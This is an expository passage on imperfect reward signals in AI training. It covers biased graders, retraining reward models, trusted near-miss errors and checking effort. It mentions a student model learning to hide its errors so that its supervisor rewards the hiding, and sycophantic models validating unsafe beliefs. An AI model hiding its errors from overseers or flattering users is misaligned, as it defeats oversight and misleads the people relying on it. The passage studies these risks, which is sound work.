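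Other imperfect rewards do no such damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* emphasises that the effect depends on how a reward's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. A judge's average accuracy does not reveal this. Feng and colleagues give an example in which developers use a grader to choose between methods of estimating a model's confidence. The grader accepted only exact matches to a reference answer. It rejected 42% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, so every error favoured methods that gave correct answers too little confidence. The methods chosen this way looked better than the model's own stated confidence but were worse according to human grades.

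A more direct remedy is to rank the student's new answers and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeating this slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain. The supervisor must also be able to rank the new answers. If the student has learned to hide its errors, the new rankings will reward it for hiding them. A developer can instead stop training when a stronger judge's scores peak, as would be possible in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but there may be no stronger judge for a student that has surpassed its supervisor.

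### Near misses that people trust

A wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it. Suppose one model gives the 50-tonne bridge a limit of 60 tonnes and another gives 6,000. The first answer is far less wrong, but a driver is more likely to believe it. If 80% of drivers with 60-tonne lorries would trust the first answer and 1% would trust the second, the first would lead to 80 times as many overweight lorries on the bridge.

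A more accurate model can also do more harm if people check its answers less. If 500 of its 1,000 answers are wrong and people check 99% of the answers, they miss about 5 errors. If only 50 are wrong but people check half the answers, they miss about 25. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) raises a related concern that models that agree with their users too readily can validate unsafe beliefs or wrong decisions when the stakes are high.

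Supervisors should still rank 60 above 6,000, because a student trained on the reverse ranking would learn to write absurd answers. Truth and safe use are separate aims, so supervisors can rank answers by how wrong they are, while developers and users decide what evidence an answer needs before anybody acts on it. For example, an engineer could test the bridge, or the model's output could include how uncertain the estimate is.

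Keeping the aims separate is harder when a developer cannot control how people use the answers. The developer may prefer a student that declines to give a limit over one that gives a plausible wrong limit. The student cannot learn to decline from pairs of numerical answers, so the developer would have to include refusals in the comparisons and decide how to rank them against near misses.
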